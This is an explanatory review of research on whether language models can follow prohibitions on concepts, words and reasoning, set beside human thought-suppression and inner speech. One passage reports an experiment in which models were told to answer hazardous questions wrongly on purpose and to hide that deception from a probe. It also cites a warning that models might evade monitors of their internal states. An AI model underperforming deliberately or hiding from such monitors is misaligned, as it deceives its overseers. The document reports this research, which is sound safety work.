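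Unlike Wegner's ironic process theory, this account doesn't need a process that searches for the forbidden concept or checks for failure. If it is right, a forbidden word should be no more active than a word that the prompt merely mentions, and probably less. Wegner's theory would predict that the forbidden word is more active, at least when the model has a second demanding task. Comparing "don't think" prompts with Lindsey's prompts that merely mention a word would help distinguish the two explanations.

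The researchers who tested 14 open models favour the simpler account because the effect appeared even in a model with only 270 million parameters, which they think is unlikely to be monitoring its own thoughts. The effect also did not clearly grow or shrink with model size. They say that confirming the mechanism would require tracing the attention heads, which they did not do.

Models also differ at the final layer, where the numbers turn into a choice of word. When Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were told to think about a concept, its representation faded to baseline by that layer, while in the Claude 3 models it remained. Lindsey compares the remaining signal to an impulse to say the word, and suggests that newer models can hold a concept silently. He also offers a more mundane explanation, that a more capable model may be more certain of the sentence's next word, and this prediction could mask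 everything else.

Tests on open models only weakly support this explanation. The model's prediction of the next word usually became confident before the concept faded, but the timing of the two was not clearly related. A strong signal at the final layer also didn't make the Qwen and Gemma models output the word, since they still had a high probability of copying the sentence correctly. Results varied by word even within a single model, as in Qwen3-14B, where "mirrors" faded by the end but "denim" did not.

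### Controlling a representation that the prompt does not name

All these experiments name the concept in the instruction. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) instead had the model work out the target from examples. They based this method on neurofeedback, in which people see a live score of their own brain activity and try to change it.

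The researchers chose a direction in a model's internal numbers, such as the one that best separated descriptions of moral and immoral behaviour. They gave the model up to 256 sentences, each labelled 0 or 1 according to where the model's numbers for that sentence fell along the direction. Without explaining what the labels meant, they then told the model to imitate one of them. The example sentences were the same whichever label they asked for, so exposure to the sentences can't easily explain a difference between the two conditions.

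In one version of the experiment, the model wrote a new sentence. In the other, the researchers supplied the sentence, so the model could not choose words that would help. The Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models shifted their internal states in the requested direction in both versions, but much less with a supplied sentence. When a model writes freely, its own words stay in the context and add to the shift. Copying experiments remove this effect, so they may underestimate how far a model's internal state can move away from a topic in ordinary writing.

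The models had the most control over the moral direction and over directions along which their activations naturally varied a lot. The effect was generally stronger in deeper layers and larger models, whereas the later tests on open models found no clear trend with size. The tasks may explain the difference, since working out a hidden rule from hundreds of examples is harder than following an instruction about aquariums. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the effect dropped sharply at the last layer, so this fading isn't limited to the most capable models.

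Lindsey points out that the model may have been preparing to write a sentence like those with the requested label, even when the researchers then supplied a different one. That preparation could have caused the change in the model's numbers. His own experiment has a similar weakness, though he tried to reduce it by making clear that the model should write only the given sentence.

Ji-An and colleagues warn that a model with this kind of control might hide from safety systems that monitor its internal numbers. The researchers who tested the open models tried this with two Qwen3 models. They told the models to answer questions about hazardous knowledge incorrectly and ordinary questions normally, and used a probe trained to detect deception. In some trials, they also told the model that a researcher was using such a probe and that it should suppress the signs of deception.

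The models still deliberately gave wrong answers to about nine in ten of the hazardous questions, and the instruction did not weaken the probe at any layer. The Gemma replication had predicted this sort of result. Gemma can copy a sentence about a sunset without representing blood, but a model that gives wrong answers on purpose probably needs to represent what it is doing.

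## Do models follow instructions about how to reason?

The sentences that Claude and Gemma copied were only a few words long. A reasoning trace can run to thousands of words, and the model writes it while solving a problem, so it has to follow an instruction about the trace for much longer. In Kwon and colleagues' ReasonIF experiment, mentioned earlier, six open models followed instructions in 57.3% of answers but only 15.6% of traces.

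### What the scores include

ReasonIF has 300 questions from five existing tests, ranging from primary-school arithmetic to competition mathematics and graduate-level science. Kwon and colleagues paired each question with one of six instructions, chosen at random. Simple programs checked features such as commas and lower-case letters, and a language detector checked the language. The models had 14 billion to 671 billion parameters.

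Every model followed instructions less often in its traces than in its answers. The best, Qwen3-235B, followed 78.7% of the instructions in its answers and 25.0% in its traces. Results also varied widely between instructions. All six models reasoned in the requested language at least 27% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 always did. But no model wrote a trace entirely in capitals or in JSON, a structured data format, when asked to, though GPT-OSS-120B used JSON in 75% of the answers where it was requested.

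A model can get some of these points without following any instructions. Kwon and colleagues set the word limit by having a model answer the questions with no instruction, then choosing a length that only 20% of its outputs stayed under. A model that ignores the limit should still meet it about 20% of the time. They describe a separate limit for each model, but according to an appendix they used the lengths from GPT-OSS-120B, which usually writes the shortest traces, so the other five models would probably meet the limit less than 20% of the time if they ignored it.

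The language instruction has a similar problem, because the requested language was English in 14 of the 52 cases. Models usually reason in English when the question is in English, so the lowest language scores are about what a model would get if it always reasoned in English.

| Instruction about the reasoning | Questions | Likely score for a model that ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Use only a named language | 52 | 27%, if it always reasons in English |
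| Stay under a word limit | 53 | 20% or less |
| End with a set disclaimer | 49 | 0% |
| Use JSON | 47 | 0% |
| Write in capitals | 43 | 0% |
| Use no commas | 56 | Close to 0% |

A model that ignored all six instructions would therefore score about 8% overall, more than half the average for traces. GPT-OSS-20B scored 11%. Answers that ignored the instructions would get a similar score, or perhaps a higher one if the reasoning in an answer is shorter than the trace before it, but that can't explain their average of 57.3%.

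### Does the model apply the instruction to the right text?

Kwon and colleagues' prompts for answers were clearer than those for traces about where the instruction applied. For answers, they told the model to put its reasoning in the main response between two labels and format it according to the rule. For traces, they wrote only "Format your reasoning according to the following rule", which a model could take to mean the explanation it is about to give the user.

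In an example from Together AI's post *Large Reasoning Models Fail to Follow Instructions During Reasoning* (2025), GPT-OSS-120B had to find the angle between two lines while reasoning only in Spanish. It worked out the answer in English, then ended its trace with "Let's produce Spanish reasoning then final answer." The instruction had some effect, but the model treated it as applying to what it wrote after the trace.

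Kwon and colleagues checked for this kind of misunderstanding by using a prompt that named the markers around the trace. This made no significant difference in the three models they tested, but none of those was a GPT-OSS model, so a misunderstanding could still account for some of the failures in that family.

Models also have trouble with a much smaller request. *Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2025) asked open models to begin their reasoning with "I am a large language model." before answering 198 difficult science questions. Qwen3-8B and Magistral-Small did so slightly more than half the time, and the others did so less often. Phi-4-reasoning-plus included the sentence about 90% of the time, but usually at the end of its reasoning. Qwen3-14B and QwQ-32B tended to put it at the start of the answer. Qwen3-1.7B almost never wrote it anywhere.

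The sentence has nothing to do with science, so Chen and colleagues also tried one about checking that the model had understood the question. The models failed in the same ways. Since the prompt contained the exact words the model had to write, contextual entrainment should have made them a little more likely. Even with that and a direct request, most of these models did not put the sentence in the right place.

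Training may explain why models follow instructions about the answer better than instructions about the trace. Chen and colleagues noticed that when Phi-4-reasoning-plus was predicting the output of computer code, it repeatedly checked in its trace that the final answer would have the required format. They point out that during training, an automatic grader can reward a correct answer only if it can find that answer in the text. Training therefore rewards the model for formatting its answers correctly, but a grader that looks only at answers doesn't reward it for formatting its trace. Kwon and colleagues also suspect that the cause is training that rewards correct answers and gives little weight to traces.

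### The ban on commas

ReasonIF contains only one pure prohibition: "When reasoning, refrain from the use of any commas." The language instruction also forbids something, but it supplies a replacement.

The comma ban can't have scored lower than the instructions to use capitals and JSON, because no trace followed either of them. If prohibitions were especially likely to fail, it should have had the lowest score. But it did much worse than the language instruction in at least one model. DeepSeek-R1 always used the requested language. Since its overall score was no higher than 25%, it avoided commas in at most about 41% of the traces where it was told to. For GPT-OSS-20B, a similar calculation gives a maximum of about a third.

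These scores depend partly on how many chances a model has to fail. One comma anywhere in the trace breaks the ban. If each sentence has the same probability *q* of containing no commas, and the sentences are independent, then for a trace of *n* sentences:

p(no commas in the trace) = qⁿ

A model that keeps commas out of 95% of its sentences would succeed in 60% of ten-sentence traces but only 13% of forty-sentence traces. An instruction to write in capitals is just as strict, since one lower-case letter breaks it. A language detector is probably less strict, because a trace with a few English words can still be mostly Spanish.

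This kind of scoring also can't show whether the ban backfired, because a trace fails whether it has two commas or two hundred. Researchers would need to count the commas and compare that number with the number in traces written under a different instruction. The disclaimer instruction would be a reasonable choice, because it also contains a comma but doesn't forbid commas.

Newer models have trouble with bans on words too. According to *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied only 5% of the time when told to avoid certain words in its reasoning, such as "chromosome" in a genetics problem. But such words are hard to avoid in these problems, and a model that ignored the ban might do no better.

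### Harder questions

Models followed instructions less often on the kinds of questions they answered less accurately. Kwon and colleagues compared each model's accuracy on the five sets of questions with how often its reasoning traces followed the instructions. The correlation was positive for all six models and averaged 0.784, although each model's correlation is based on only five points.

Longer traces could explain part of this, since harder questions usually need longer reasoning, which gives the model more chances to break a rule. When the researchers adjusted for length, the correlation fell from 0.863 to 0.335 in Qwen3-235B and from 0.387 to 0.101 in DeepSeek-R1, but hardly changed in the two GPT-OSS models. Five data points per model are too few to determine how much of the correlation is due to length.

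ReasonIF found that models comply less with instructions about their reasoning on harder questions. Difficulty may resemble cognitive load, which in Wegner's theory brings a forbidden thought to mind more often, but the correlations don't test this because they combine all six instructions, most of which tell the model to do something.

Kwon and colleagues also tried telling a model when its trace had broken the rule and asking the question again. Compliance rose by an average of 16.6 percentage points but remained below 45% in every model. Some of the improvement came from the word limit, which became easier to meet because models often wrote less the second time.

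### Training models to follow instructions in the trace

If models ignore these instructions because they weren't trained to follow them, a little training should help. Kwon and colleagues edited GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning traces to fit the instructions. A program put the text in capitals or removed the commas, and another language model translated or shortened it. The researchers then trained GPT-OSS-20B on 238 of these edited traces.

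The share of instructions the model followed in its reasoning traces rose from 11% to 27%. Compliance rose from zero to 35% for writing in capitals, 9% for JSON and 14% for the disclaimer. Accuracy on the questions fell from 77% to 73%. With another 715 examples, overall compliance reached 44%, but accuracy fell to 68%.

This suggests the original low score was at least partly due to training rather than a fixed limit on what the model could control. But the training used the same six kinds of instruction as the test, so GPT-OSS-20B may have learned those six without getting better at following instructions in general.

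*From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning* (Puerto, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by training and testing on different kinds of instruction. The 1,000 training examples included instructions such as writing the trace as a dialogue, writing it in the voice of Albert Einstein, or using only deduction. The training made models worse at following instructions in their answers. Qwen3 8B, for example, fell from 87% to 47% on a general test of instruction-following. The researchers therefore trained a second set of added weights for the answer and switched to it when the trace ended, which brought Qwen3 8B back to 86%.

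With both sets of weights in use, the results for traces on the general test, and for accuracy on a separate set of maths problems, were:

| Model | Trace compliance before | Trace compliance after | Maths accuracy before | Maths accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 34% | 56% | 28% | 15% |
| Qwen3 4B | 36% | 65% | 41% | 22% |
| Qwen3 8B | 39% | 76% | 41% | 23% |
| Qwen3 14B | 38% | 68% | 45% | 28% |
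| Phi 4 3.8B | 39% | 42% | 35% | 20% |
| Phi 4 14B | 42% | 47% | 41% | 26% |

The Qwen models became much better at following new instructions in their traces, so they had learned something more general than a few formats. The Phi models improved only slightly.

All six became much worse at maths. Puerto and colleagues attribute this largely to a trade-off between reasoning well and following instructions, which other researchers have also found. Fu, Li and colleagues, for instance, report in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* that models that reason more effectively often follow users' instructions less well. But the Phi models lost about 15 points of accuracy while gaining 3 to 5 points in compliance, which is hard to explain by the trade-off alone. The small training set is a likely cause, as Puerto and colleagues acknowledge. It consisted of easy arithmetic problems and may have taught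 the models habits that don't suit harder ones.

Researchers can also control the language of a trace without any training. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) did this by writing the first words of the trace for the model, such as "By request, I will begin to think in English". Models sometimes ignore an ordinary request for a language, but this opening reliably kept the rest of the trace in the chosen language. The models could already reason in that language, and seem mainly to have needed help starting. Controlling the language this way may still reduce accuracy, as *When Models Reason in Your Language* (2025) found.

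### Telling a model not to reason

A user who wants a quick reply may tell a model to skip the reasoning. *When Can Large Reasoning Models Save Thinking?* (2025) found that reasoning models given this kind of instruction sometimes answered at once and sometimes started reasoning again. They were more likely to start again when they were less certain what to write next at the point where the reasoning should have ended. The extra reasoning often helped them get the right answer.

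Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, tested this on newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini-3-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They first switched off the models' reasoning mode, or set it to minimal for Gemini. The models often still reasoned, working through the problem in the answer instead. The researchers then added the instruction "Give the final answer directly without any reasoning."

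They used GPT-5.5 to judge whether each response contained a real step of reasoning, such as a calculation, and not just a phrase like "The answer is". Five people who checked a sample agreed with its judgements 98.8% of the time on average. The share of responses with visible reasoning was:

| Type of question | Reasoning mode off | Also told not to reason |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5.2% | 0.1% |
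| Multiple choice | 45.6% | 5.4% |
| Open-ended maths | 99.7% | 62.0% |

Even when clearly told not to reason, the models still did so in most of their responses to open-ended maths questions. But they reasoned less on all three types of question than they did without the instruction, so it didn't backfire, even though it named what they were supposed to avoid.

The difference between the rows comes from the form of the question as well as its subject. Lei and colleagues took multiple-choice questions with numerical answers and rewrote them in two other forms, one asking whether a proposed answer was correct and one asking for the number with no options given. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-32B showed visible reasoning in 37% of responses when judging a proposed answer, 87% when choosing from a list, and 90% when finding the number itself.

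Models seem to keep reasoning when they need to work something out. On the open-ended questions, the instruction to answer directly lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points in the models whose reasoning mode could be switched off completely. In a more forceful version, the researchers began the response for four of the models with "The answer is", and accuracy on the same questions fell from 84% to 33%. A model that stops reasoning may therefore get the question wrong, whereas a person loses nothing by managing not to think of a white bear.

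### Ignoring an instruction or being driven by it

The students in the white bear experiment were clearly trying to follow the instruction, even though they kept thinking of the bear. By contrast, the GPT-OSS-120B trace about the angle between two lines is in English from the first word, with no attempt at Spanish.

One possible reason is that models lose track of the instruction while reasoning. *When Thinking Fails* tested more than 20 models and found that writing out reasoning often made them worse at following instructions in their answers, and often drew their attention away from the words of the instruction. In Wegner's theory, people fail for nearly the opposite reason, because part of the mind keeps checking for the thing they are trying to avoid.

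Models can also ignore an instruction to reason more. When Lei and colleagues turned off the models' reasoning mode and told them to think step by step, most showed more of their reasoning. But GPT-5.4 still usually gave only the answer to yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. It seems to have kept answering in its usual way, as other models did when they kept reasoning after being told to stop.

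Most of the ReasonIF results don't show whether a model ignored an instruction or did the opposite because of it. The models normally reason in English prose with commas and lower-case letters, so a model told to use capitals would write much the same thing in either case. Forbidding something that models rarely do would be more informative. If researchers told a model not to reason in capitals, a model that ignored them would write as usual, whereas an ironic effect would make capitals appear in the trace.

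## Does naming a replacement work better than a prohibition?

Thinking of a replacement, such as Wegner's red Volkswagen, can reduce the rebound of a suppressed thought in people and help them forget it. If models resemble people in this respect, an instruction that supplies an alternative should work better than a bare prohibition. The human evidence for an immediate benefit is weaker, because the Volkswagen made little difference while people were still trying not to think of a white bear.

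Replacing a prohibition can change several things at once. Someone who wants a description of Paris without the Eiffel Tower could write:

| Instruction | Names the target | Forbids it | Supplies an alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do not mention the Eiffel Tower." | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Do not mention the Eiffel Tower. Describe the Louvre instead." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Describe the Louvre." | No | No | Yes |

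The Volkswagen group in the human experiment had both a ban and an alternative, so the closest match is to keep the ban and add "Describe the Louvre instead." Replacing the ban with the alternative also removes the words "Eiffel Tower" from the prompt. Contextual entrainment would then make this prompt work better even if naming the Louvre had no effect.

### What developers recommend

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends telling Claude what to do instead of what not to do. Its example replaces "Do not use markdown in your response" with "Your response should be composed of smoothly flowing prose paragraphs." Markdown is notation for headings, bold text and bullet points.

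OpenAI gives similar advice in *Best practices for prompt engineering with the OpenAI API*. Its example is a customer-service prompt that forbids asking for a username or password. The improved version tells the model to diagnose the problem and refer the customer to a help page, but it still tells the model to refrain from asking for usernames or passwords. Any improvement could come from the help page or the fuller description of the job. Neither company gives measurements to support its advice.

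Both companies also use prohibitions in their own sample prompts. In its longer prompt against markdown, Anthropic asks for flowing prose, then adds "DO NOT use ordered lists" and "NEVER output a series of overly short bullet points". To improve the instruction "NEVER use ellipses", Anthropic keeps the ban and explains that a text-to-speech engine won't be able to pronounce them. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* includes a prompt that lists stock phrases to avoid, including "delve", "foster" and "it's worth noting".

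OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends keeping words like "NEVER" and "ALWAYS" for rules without exceptions, such as safety rules and required formats. For matters of judgement, such as when to search for more information, it recommends explaining how to decide rather than giving a rigid rule, whether positive or negative.

In practice, programmers rarely have to choose between the two kinds of instruction. According to *Prompts in the Wild*, negative instructions make up 7% of the instructions in programmers' prompts. Only 0.5% of those negative instructions express the prompt's main task, and the rest accompany a positive request.

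### Different wordings of the same requirement

Zhan and colleagues, whose tests of exact word counts appeared earlier, also compared positive and negative wordings of other requirements. The share of responses that complied was:

| Requirement | Positive wording | "Do not" wording | "Avoid" wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exact number of words (11 models) | 49.5% | 39.0% | 28.9% |
| A given keyword exactly once (6 models) | 77.4% | 55.3% | 44.3% |
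| Between 8 and 12 words (6 models) | 89.4% | 85.8% | 80.6% |
| Only JSON, with set fields (6 models) | 13.1% | 16.1% | 20.6% |

Positive wording worked best for the counts and the keyword, but worst for JSON. Small changes to the negative wording also mattered. "Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly" the required number of words reached 46.9%, almost as high as the positive version. Five people judged what the word-count instructions meant. For each wording, at least 90% of their judgements were that it required the exact number, so most of the wordings were probably clear enough.

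Across seven models, the share of responses that left out the keyword rose from 22.8% with the positive wording to 58.9% with the "avoid" wording, and repeated use stayed uncommon. This is hard to reconcile with an ironic effect, in which naming a word in an "avoid" instruction would make models use it too often. Some models may have taken "avoid" to apply to the keyword itself.

These experiments test only the phrasing. Every version asks for the same result, so none offers an alternative that the others lack. The results support positive wording for some requirements, but they can't show whether naming a replacement helps a model avoid a topic.

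### Training a model to avoid a topic

In *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (2024), Castricato, Lile and colleagues studied instructions that ban one subject and tell the model to discuss another. They trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to prefer replies revised after a critique to the original versions. The trained model did significantly better at following such instructions than the standard chat version of Llama 2 and a baseline that relied on prompting, and about as well as GPT-4.

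But the task always included a preferred subject, so the model may have learned to switch to a preferred subject more than to avoid an unwanted one. Vasileva's tests showed that newer models need less help, at least with single words.

An experiment with robots also suggests that trouble with negated instructions depends on training. In *Tell Robot What Not to Do* (2026), robots trained only on positive instructions succeeded in 229 of 250 attempts when the instructions were positive, but only 31 of 250 when they were negated. With a training method designed to teach negation, they succeeded in 222 of 250 attempts with negated instructions and did almost as well as before with positive ones. The method needed no demonstrations of robots carrying out negated instructions.

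### Writing reasoning towards a known answer

In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared a ban with a plan. Developers often have good answers to questions but no record of the reasoning behind them. In reverse chain-of-thought generation, they give a model both the question and the answer, have it write reasoning that leads from one to the other, and then train a second model, the student, on that reasoning.

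The student will not have the answer when it has to reason for itself. If the first model only justified an answer it could see (post-hoc rationalisation), the student may learn to argue confidently for conclusions it hasn't worked out.

Peng and colleagues call the answer's influence on the reasoning "anchoring" and measured it in three ways. Lexical anchoring is the share of the answer's content words that turn up in the reasoning, leaving out words from the question and giving rarer words more weight. Probabilistic anchoring is how much easier the answer becomes to predict once a model has read the reasoning. Trajectory anchoring is how much easier the reasoning becomes to predict for a model that can see the answer:

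trajectory anchoring = average of [H(next token | question, reasoning so far) − H(next token | question, answer, reasoning so far)]

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If four next words are equally likely without the answer and only two with it, entropy falls from 2 bits to 1. The researchers measured this difference at five points in each piece of reasoning.

The questions came from a public chatbot-comparison site, and Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 wrote the reasoning. A neutral prompt set no restrictions. A second prompt contained three instructions not to state or hint at the answer in the explanation. A harsher version added a threat of severe punishment "by the Almighty Ruler" if the model leaked the answer.

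The alternative was to have the model first write a structural plan and then write reasoning that followed it. The plan had 6 to 12 short steps, each with a label such as retrieval, inference or evaluation. Each step was supposed to describe an operation without its result, such as "calculate the ratio" and not "calculate 0.5".

The scores below run from 0 to 100, where 0 means the reasoning matches what a model wrote without the answer. The last column comes from a second test with a larger model.

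| Instructions | Lexical | Probabilistic | Trajectory | Trajectory, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 41.9 | 52.3 | 47.5 | 49.6 |
| Ban | 40.2 | 50.6 | 52.5 | 50.8 |
| Ban with a threat | 40.5 | 49.4 | 52.7 | 50.4 |
| Plan | 30.3 | 40.8 | 33.3 | 43.4 |

In the smaller model, the bans slightly reduced the visible signs of the answer but raised trajectory anchoring by about 11%. The plan lowered all three measures.

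The plan also produced better training material. On ArenaHard, a test of open-ended questions, a Qwen3-8B student scored 50.8 after training on neutral reasoning, 51.5 with the ban, 52.8 with the threat and 56.3 with the plan. On a test of longer conversations, it scored 38.2 with neutral reasoning, 35.5 with the ban, 33.0 with the threat and 39.4 with the plan. Compared with neutral reasoning, the plan raised both scores, while the ban and the threat slightly raised the first and lowered the second.

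### Does the ban make the model monitor the answer?

Peng and colleagues explain these results with ironic process theory. They argue that the model has to keep checking what it writes against the answer to avoid revealing it, and that this checking strengthens the answer's influence. A plan gives the model something else to work towards.

But trajectory anchoring could rise without any checking. Suppose a user asks where to go on holiday, the answer is Lisbon, and the neutral reasoning names Lisbon in its second sentence. From then on, seeing the answer does little to help predict what comes next, because the reasoning already contains it. If a ban keeps Lisbon out of the reasoning, seeing the answer helps much more, so trajectory anchoring would be higher because the ban had worked.

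The bans hid only a little of the answer, so this may not explain the whole rise, but the rise is also small. Two other variants that Peng and colleagues label as suppression fit the same pattern. They made the answer easier to recover than the neutral prompt did and had lower trajectory anchoring (30.4 and 29.9, against 31.5 for neutral, before rescaling). This explanation doesn't account for the plan, which gave away less of the answer by the end but still had lower trajectory anchoring.

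The rise is also fragile. It was only about 2% with Qwen3-8B. The two tests have identical lexical scores, which suggests that the second test rescored the same reasoning with a different model. If so, most of the increase disappeared when the scoring model changed. An earlier version of the study used a different measure, and its "ironic increase" was no longer robust after recalibration. The new measure suits the question better because it compares predictions with and without the answer. The researchers have not yet looked inside the model for signs of monitoring, such as more attention to the answer under a ban.

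A simpler possibility is that the bans changed little because the answer stayed in the context, where the model could use it whatever the instructions said. But the answer was also available in both stages of the plan method, so its presence alone can't explain why the plan did better. Removing the answer once the plan was finished would show how much the plan can do by itself, but Peng and colleagues do not report that test. When they swapped in a different answer to the same question, the words of the reasoning changed slightly less with the plan than with the neutral prompt. They did not include the bans in that comparison.

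The plan may also work because it adds useful information. A model that can see the answer writes the steps, and they can guide the reasoning without stating the result. Halfway through, reasoning written from a plan made the answer more predictable than neutral reasoning did, though it fell behind later. In a version where the researchers trained models to use plans, removing the step descriptions lowered the student's ArenaHard score from 59.5 to 53.4, while removing only the labels lowered it to 55.8. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from what the plan contains.

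The prompts differ in other ways too. The plan prompt is much longer, with detailed rules about how to reason and an instruction not to reuse the answer's wording in the plan. The ban prompts leave out the neutral prompt's request to show logical connections. A cleaner experiment would add the same ban to both the neutral prompt and the plan prompt. If bans cause monitoring, trajectory anchoring should rise in both cases, after controlling for how much of the answer the reasoning reveals.

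### When a plain prohibition is enough

Naming a replacement restricts a model more than a ban does. "Describe the Louvre" steers the model away from the Eiffel Tower, but also from the Seine and the rest of Paris, and the model may still mention the tower in passing. When one thing is unacceptable and almost anything else will do, as with OpenAI's list of stock phrases, a ban is more precise.

Word bans also work fairly well when the model has other things to write, as in the Taboo experiment, where the prompt offered no replacements.

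Prohibitions work less well when the forbidden word is the obvious answer. In 903 of Rana's prompts, the model would have given the forbidden word at least 80% of the time without the ban. When the model gave its most probable answer, the ban held in 465 of them and failed in 438. The ban lowered the word's probability by an average of 0.90 where it held, but only 0.19 where it failed. A replacement might help most in these cases, since a model told not to answer "Paris" otherwise has to find something else to say about the capital of France. Rana suggests wording that doesn't name the forbidden word, or filtering the output afterwards, but tested neither.

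For a fixed list of words, developers can also block the forbidden tokens, a method Candussio and colleagues included in their Taboo experiments. The model then doesn't need an instruction to avoid those words, though it can still describe what they mean.

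## Is a model's written reasoning like inner speech?

Keeping certain words out of a reasoning trace might not change a model's answer, or it might stop the model from finding the answer, depending on how much the model relies on those words to reason. Psychologists disagree about the same question in people, who often talk silently to themselves while working something out. This inner speech could be part of the thinking, or it could mostly accompany thinking that takes place in some other form.

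### How speech turns inward

The psychologist Lev Vygotsky argued that inner speech begins as conversation. A parent helping with a jigsaw asks a child where the blue piece goes. Later, the child asks the same thing aloud while playing alone, which psychologists call private speech, and eventually asks it silently. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough's review *Inner Speech* (2015) reports that almost all children use private speech and that it can last into adulthood.

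John B. Watson, the founder of behaviourism, thought private speech simply gets quieter until nobody can hear it. Vygotsky thought it also changes form. People know what they are talking to themselves about, so they can leave out most of a sentence, and one word can have many private associations. Someone who silently says "interview" may mean the appointment, their nerves about it and the need to prepare.

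Fernyhough later distinguished expanded inner speech, which still resembles a conversation, from condensed inner speech, which has lost most of its sounds and grammar. He proposed that people normally use the condensed form and switch to the expanded form under stress or when a problem is hard. A model's reasoning trace looks more like the expanded form because it is written in full sentences.

The evidence that inner speech takes a condensed form is mixed. In one experiment, people recited tongue-twisters silently and reported their mistakes. Their slips tended to produce real words, as slips do in ordinary speech, but didn't show the usual confusion between similar sounds, as in "reef" and "leaf". That suggests inner speech can leave out the details of sound. But other researchers did find such confusions in inner speech, and a follow-up to the first experiment found them when people silently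 mouthed the words.

In a questionnaire study of students, 77% of responses indicated at least some inner speech that goes back and forth like a conversation, and only 36% indicated any condensed inner speech. The second figure is low for what is supposed to be the normal form of inner speech, although people may not notice a thought with so few words, or may not count it as speech.

### How often do people talk to themselves?

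In an early study, college students filled in a short questionnaire about their thoughts whenever a beeper went off at random. They reported an interior monologue about three quarters of the time. Descriptive experience sampling, a method developed by the psychologist Russell Hurlburt, gives a much lower figure of around 20% to 25%. Hurlburt trains people to describe only what they were experiencing in the second or two before the beep, and then interviews them about it in detail.

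A questionnaire may lead people to report inner speech for any thought they could have put into words. Hurlburt's interviews should catch some of these cases, because people can say that they had a definite thought without words, images or other symbols. However, critics argue that the repeated interviews may change what people report. Hurlburt also found that inner speech usually comes in complete sentences, which is hard to reconcile with Fernyhough's idea that people mostly use the condensed form.

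### What happens when people can't use inner speech?

Researchers can test what inner speech does by blocking it. In a technique called articulatory suppression, people repeat something aloud, such as the days of the week, while doing another task. Doing two things at once is harder than doing one, so in a good experiment people also do the task while tapping out a pattern. If repeating words hurts performance more than tapping does, inner speech probably helps with the task.

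Memory for words shows the clearest effect. In the most influential theory of working memory, people hold words in a store that fades within one or two seconds unless they silently rehearse them, and repeating the days of the week gets in the way of rehearsal. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough's review also covers other tasks:

| Task | Effect of blocking inner speech |
|---|---|
| Remembering a list of words | Worse |
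| Sorting pictures by one feature, such as colour | Worse |
| Combining colour with geometric information | Worse |
| Holding back a response | More errors than with tapping, especially if the task also involves switching |
| Reasoning about someone's false belief | Worse in two studies, though one also found worse reasoning about goals and mechanisms |
| Judging logical arguments | Generally no worse than with a spatial task |
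| Completing visual patterns | No slower, although counting backwards did slow people down |

People don't seem to need inner speech to draw the conclusion of a logical argument. This is the most surprising result, because the arguments are in words. Inner speech does seem to help people remember the premises, especially when they hear them one at a time.

These results are hard to compare because researchers block inner speech in many different ways, as *Variability and methodological choices in articulatory suppression tasks* points out. Some experiments in the table used shadowing, in which people repeat speech as they hear it. This requires listening as well as talking, so it may disrupt more than inner speech.

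Blocking inner speech may also have affected some of the thought suppression experiments. Rehearsing a nine-digit number, a common form of cognitive load, occupies inner speech. Someone who keeps cigarettes out of mind by silently saying "think about dinner" would lose that help while rehearsing the digits. The forbidden thought might then return because the person can't use inner speech, rather than because they have run out of attention. Giving another group an equally demanding nonverbal task would help separate the two explanations.

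### People who report little inner speech

Some people say they rarely talk to themselves silently. *Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice* (Nedergaard and Lupyan, 2024) compared 46 adults who reported little inner speech with 47 who reported a lot. According to BBC Science Focus' *What your life would be like without an inner voice*, the researchers selected people with a questionnaire that included a statement about working through problems by silently talking them over with oneself.

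In one task, people saw pairs of pictures, such as a sock and a clock, and judged whether the names rhymed. Those with little inner speech were slower and less accurate than the others. They also did worse on a word memory test. But the University of Copenhagen (2024) reports that the groups did equally well at switching between tasks and at telling very similar figures apart, even though earlier research had linked both abilities to language.

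Some participants said they tapped with their index finger for one task and their middle finger for another. A person who uses a finger as a reminder may switch tasks just as well as someone who silently says "now add". Equal scores therefore don't show that inner speech is useless to the people who rely on it. The study also compared existing groups, which may differ in ways other than how much they talk to themselves.

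Nedergaard and Lupyan call the absence of inner speech "anendophasia". Lind (2025), in *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice?*, accepts the differences between people with more and less inner speech but argues that nobody has shown that some people have none. Another commentary, *Fidelity Versus Validity Using Anendophasia as an Example*, replies that anendophasia is an experience, not a theoretical construct, and that descriptive experience sampling aims to describe such experiences faithfully. The comparison between people with more and less inner speech still stands even if nobody lacks it entirely.

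### Does thinking need language?

Even people with little inner speech know a language, and they might use it without noticing. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) argue in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* that people can think without using language. They point to people with severe aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage. Some can no longer understand or produce sentences but can still solve mathematical problems, reason logically and work out what someone else believes.

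Brain scans of healthy people support the same conclusion. A network of areas, mostly in the left hemisphere, becomes active when people read, hear or produce sentences. These areas are largely inactive when the same people do arithmetic, solve logic problems, read computer code or think about other people's beliefs, tasks that rely on other parts of the brain.

Fedorenko and colleagues also discuss deaf children who spend years with little access to speech or sign language. These children have delays in some kinds of reasoning, but they can still learn mathematics and understand chains of cause and effect. Conversely, some people with intellectual disabilities have nearly typical language. Language is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the kinds of thinking researchers have tested.

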